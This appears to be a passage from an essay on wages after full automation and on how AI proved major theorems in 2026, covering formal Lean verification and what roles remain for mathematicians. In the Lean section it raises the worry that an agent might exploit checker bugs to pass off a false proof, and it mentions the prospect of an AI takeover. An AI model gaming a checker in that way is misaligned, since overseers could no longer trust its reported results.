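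If a unit of compute costs one cent in the grocery example, a person earns 9 cents an hour and a basket costs 10 cents, so an hour's wage still buys nine-tenths of a basket. If each basket also requires land that costs $2 to rent, the basket costs $2.10, and a person has to work more than 23 hours to buy one. The difference between Restrepo's hopeful result and Barnett's grim one therefore depends largely on how scarce land and energy would be.

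Byrnes also doubts that AI companies would hire people even at a very low wage. He compares people in that future to a moody seven-year-old today. An office would pay to keep the child out because he would only get in the way. Restrepo's formula leaves this out because it assumes that a person's work never takes up anyone else's time.

### Income without wages

Low wages don't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as their wages collapse, because people also get income from investments and other sources. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this being true. Byrnes agrees that people could do well if they owned capital or had enough political power, but thinks an AI takeover is more likely.

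Restrepo makes a similar point about land. If AI made land so scarce that wages fell, rents would rise, and total income from labour and land would still be higher than before AGI. A family with two of the fields in the earlier example could grow food on one and become rich by renting out the other. But a family with no land would get only the lower wage.

Investments are unevenly spread too. BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink says about 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in financial markets (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns.

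The necessary tax could be small. When the 100 workers in the grocery economy earn 90 of its 9,000 baskets, a tax of about 1% on the income from compute would double their income. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might by then have overwhelming political power, which they could use to resist the tax and perhaps to pay workers less than the value of the compute that the workers save.

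## What mathematicians still do after the AI results of 2026

Restrepo models a future in which compute can do every kind of work. No profession has reached that point, but research mathematics came closer in 2026 than other intellectual fields, so it is a good test of three of the replies, which are that people would still supply the questions, the judgement and the checking.

### Five results, from May to December

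In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie on a flat surface. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that when *n* is large, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The mathematician Yang-Hui He wrote in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that it succeeded by applying methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not normally use. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), and Will Sawin then found a better one.

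In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches space near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial rule can undo the first. A counterexample has such a determinant but turns two different lists into the same one, so nothing can undo it. Anyone can check that by multiplying out the polynomials. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that Claude's counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

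More results followed in August and September, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. called normal for mathematics at this level.

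One of the papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about *x*^(1/2), and the paper proved a limit of about *x*^(7/8). There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. Ignoring smaller factors, the estimate of that number could be off by up to 100 trillion under the October result, but by only 100 million under the full hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought even the weaker result was "complete science fiction".

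On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean community certified it the next day.

On December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026). The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in various number systems.

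| Result | Who chose the problem | Who guided the work | Who checked it | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Erdős | Mathematicians, who put the question to the AI | Nine outside mathematicians | Mathematicians, including Sawin |
| Jacobian (July) | Keller | Mathematicians, who put the question to the AI | Anyone willing to do the algebra | Tao, among others |
| OpenAI's papers (October) | Many mathematicians, with OpenAI choosing from their problems | Hardly anyone, in most cases | Lean for some, mathematicians for others | AI wrote the papers, and mathematicians are still digesting them |
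| Riemann (November) | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge, with Claude ahead of him by the end | Lean and several independent programs | Nobody completely |
| Cohen–Lenstra (December) | Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra, in the 1980s | Carlo Pagano, with a team of AI agents | A computer, for the main theorems | DeepMind, in its paper |

Machines had taken over most of the work of finding proofs, and by autumn they were also checking many proofs line by line. They often needed little guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on only about 9% of them.

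Guidance from people may still help with the hardest problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath project includes 49 open problems. By autumn, AI alone had solved five of them, and people working with AI had solved another five. The two most important solutions, rated a "major advance" and a "breakthrough" by the project, were both joint work. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied much of the mathematics that he didn't know. These cases suggest that AI is still worse than people at setting the direction, but nobody has reported how Claude would have done on the Riemann hypothesis by itself.

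### How a computer certifies a proof

Mathematicians used to rely mainly on referees to check proofs, who sometimes miss mistakes. Hales (2026) explained in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, the author writes out every definition and step as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

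The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that people wanted. Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean if it is stated as "if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*", because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A more dangerous mistake would be to write a statement that is true but much easier to prove than the real theorem. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

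Buzzard therefore proposed four tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that Alpöge's proof had passed them all:

1. The statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared them.
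4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Machines also did most of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the proof in under 28 minutes in Andrew Sutherland's tests at MIT. Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, a programming agent, so Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. The verdict came from ordinary programs that anyone can run again. Claude's involvement in both steps would be a serious weakness if the verdict had depended on its opinion.

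Those programs could have bugs. In 2026 AI became very good at finding them, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of producing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he had never seen an agent try this unless asked to. He still built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann hypothesis. The best protection against a dishonest AI was therefore a better program, because no human could have read 17 million lines.

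People can now check their own work this way too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. In the verification model described earlier, AI produces more than people have the resources to check, but in mathematics AI has also made checking much less work.

The main job left for people is the first test, checking that the statement means what it should. This can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

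AI could probably read those definitions too, and might do it better. But a person who wants to know whether the theorem answers their question has to at least understand what it states. That will remain true however good AI gets, though checking statements doesn't require many people. The Lean statement of OpenAI's *x*^(7/8) result, for example, is nine lines long.

Someone also has to decide which definitions belong in a shared library and how they should fit together. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems" but opposes rushing to formalise everything, because doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. People now trust Mathlib because human experts have checked it. If AI learned to organise a library as well as it proves theorems, people would no longer have to do this work.

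### Deciding what is worth asking

Yang-Hui He concluded that "a human must still decide what is worth asking". He pointed out that the major results of the summer all began with mathematicians who cared about the question. They were usually professionals, but an amateur with school-level mathematics got a correct proof of one Erdős problem from an AI.

But this doesn't show that AI would choose problems badly, because hardly anyone let it choose. AI companies had good reason to give their models famous problems, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis impresses people in a way that a proof of something the model had thought up itself might not. He thinks the companies took up mathematics because they want to sell verifiable answers, not because they find it interesting.

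He and his colleagues have proposed a better test of whether AI can ask questions. They named it after Bryan Birch, who helped formulate a famous conjecture in the 1960s by studying data from a computer. To pass the Birch Test, an AI must find something without human steering, and the finding must be clear enough to state as a conjecture and hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. No major conjecture by AI has passed.

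One result from He's own research came close to passing the test. He and three colleagues used machine learning to find an unexpected pattern in data about elliptic curves. They called the pattern "murmurations" because its graph looks like a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the test because people steered the discovery. He is neutral about whether AI will ever create new fields, and notes that solving open problems already takes creativity.

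So people may keep this role for now because AI is worse at it and because few have asked AI to do it. The role may also be harder to automate than proving theorems, because an AI can attempt a proof thousands of times and find out each time whether it works, while mathematicians may need decades to learn whether a conjecture was worth making. But AI can already make rough judgements of importance. Leech and colleagues compared the October results with a list of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI systems, and found apparent proofs for 90 of them.

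AI also still draws heavily on techniques that people invented. Roman Sauer likes to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different part of mathematics. In the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, he wrote that he was stunned to find this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Perhaps AI will keep needing new techniques from people, but a system that can find two new uses for one may also learn to invent its own.

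### Understanding proofs that machines found

Hadari and Koberda argued that when Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians gained knowledge but not yet understanding. They could give good grounds for accepting the theorem, but they couldn't yet explain how the ideas in the proof fit together. The certificate ended with the hope that mathematicians would help to explain the new ideas.

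People have begun this work with help from AI. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is an unfinished 265-page guide written with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 statements that it doesn't prove, so a reader can follow only part of the argument. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. A shorter proof isn't necessarily a clear one, but both projects show that AI can already help with explanation.

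Tao has responded to the large number of AI results by saying "We have to slow down", a line that He set beside David Hilbert's motto from 1930, "We must know, we will know." A mathematician who took a week to absorb each of OpenAI's 722 papers would need almost 14 years. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. At that rate, the results on all 372 problems took about 1,100 hours, or a month and a half. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand major results by AI.

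Slowing down would give people time to understand, but it wouldn't make them better than AI at explaining. OpenAI has promised clearer papers, and an AI might eventually write the best possible textbook on the Riemann hypothesis. Readers would still have to do the understanding themselves, just as a piano student with an excellent teacher still has to practise. This role belongs to people because its purpose is for them to understand.

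Understanding can also lead to better mathematics, as it did when Sawin improved the proof about unit distances. People would lose that practical advantage if AI also became better than them at improving proofs. They could still value their own understanding, as the Copernican view allows, but it would no longer contribute to the proof.

### Whether mathematics is a human practice by definition

Some mathematicians think the main purpose of their work was always human understanding. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematics progresses when people understand more, and that the definitions, theorems and proofs on the page represent this progress poorly. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, described research as a "collective adventure" and compared the use of AI to doping. She also blamed mathematicians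 for treating colleagues as heroes for their technical power and number of publications, long before AI could outdo them at both.

Defining mathematics as something people do would mean that AI can't replace mathematicians, however many theorems it proves, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to pay them. An engineer who needs a theorem can use a certified proof that no person understands. Hales says the value of mathematics lies in its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", and Lean can provide that reliability without a person reading the proof.

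Most theorems in pure mathematics, though, never had an engineer waiting to use them. Shalit (*What's not new*, 2026) wrote that even celebrated results often matter only to a handful of other mathematicians, and joked that he had his existential crisis about this decades ago. Mathematicians have therefore long been able to find their work worthwhile without much outside demand. Their salaries had other justifications, such as teaching and keeping experts available, and these justifications depend on being able to tell who the experts are.

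Judging mathematicians' expertise by their papers has become harder. According to Hadari and Koberda, the mathematician Daniel Litt has stressed that institutions used mathematical writing as evidence of both progress in the subject and the author's expertise, and must now separate the two. A university that saw ten good papers by a job applicant could once infer that the applicant understood the subject. Now the papers may be correct and important even if the applicant understands very little of them.

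One of the two faced this problem in September, when a journal asked for his opinion of a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. A note disclosed that the author had used AI but not how much. The extent of AI use hardly mattered if the only question was whether the theorem was true, but it mattered a great deal if the journal's decision would also help to show who deserved a job.

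A university could test expertise directly, for instance by asking applicants to explain their proofs at a blackboard, but it would first need a reason to want human experts. People still need these experts to check formal statements, judge conjectures and teach, but AI could take over much of that work. Hadari and Koberda's case for keeping intellectual traditions alive would still apply, because it doesn't assume that progress requires mathematicians.

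Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem shows the difference between a result and the expertise that people gain by producing it. Buzzard had a multi-year grant to lead the formalisation of a proof in Lean. In September an Anthropic model finished one first, after 11 days according to He. Buzzard congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026) and noted that the model had followed an argument from the 1990s, while his team was formalising a more modern one. A model could presumably formalise the modern proof too, but people who spend years on such a proof learn how it works, and nobody learned that from the model's 11 days of computing.

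In the worst case for mathematicians, machines do everything from posing the problem to writing a readable paper. He expects mathematics would then become more like the humanities, where scholars have written about Plato for centuries without expecting to replace him. This future is believable, but in it society would support mathematics for its own sake.

### Why history, law and policy are different

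Because mathematical proofs and answers can be checked easily and with certainty, people could trust proofs they couldn't read. This checking also made AI easier to train, which He lists among the causes of its sudden improvement in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath's closed problems, where every answer is a single exact number, the best scores rose from about zero in April 2025 to 90% by summer 2026.

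Most intellectual work has no equivalent of a proof checker. A historian who asks why the Roman Republic fell has no agreed axioms to start from, and the evidence may be lost or forged. Two judges can disagree about whether a driver took reasonable care without either making a logical mistake. A government can't prove in advance that a tax reform will work, and even after the reform has been tried, economists may disagree about what would have happened without it.

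AI may therefore take longer to overtake people in these fields, and people will probably have checking to do there for longer, though they may not do it well. A mathematician who wrongly rejects an AI's proof can discover the mistake by running the proof through Lean, but a historian who wrongly rejects an AI's explanation may never find out. So people could keep overruling AI in history long after it has become better at history than they are.
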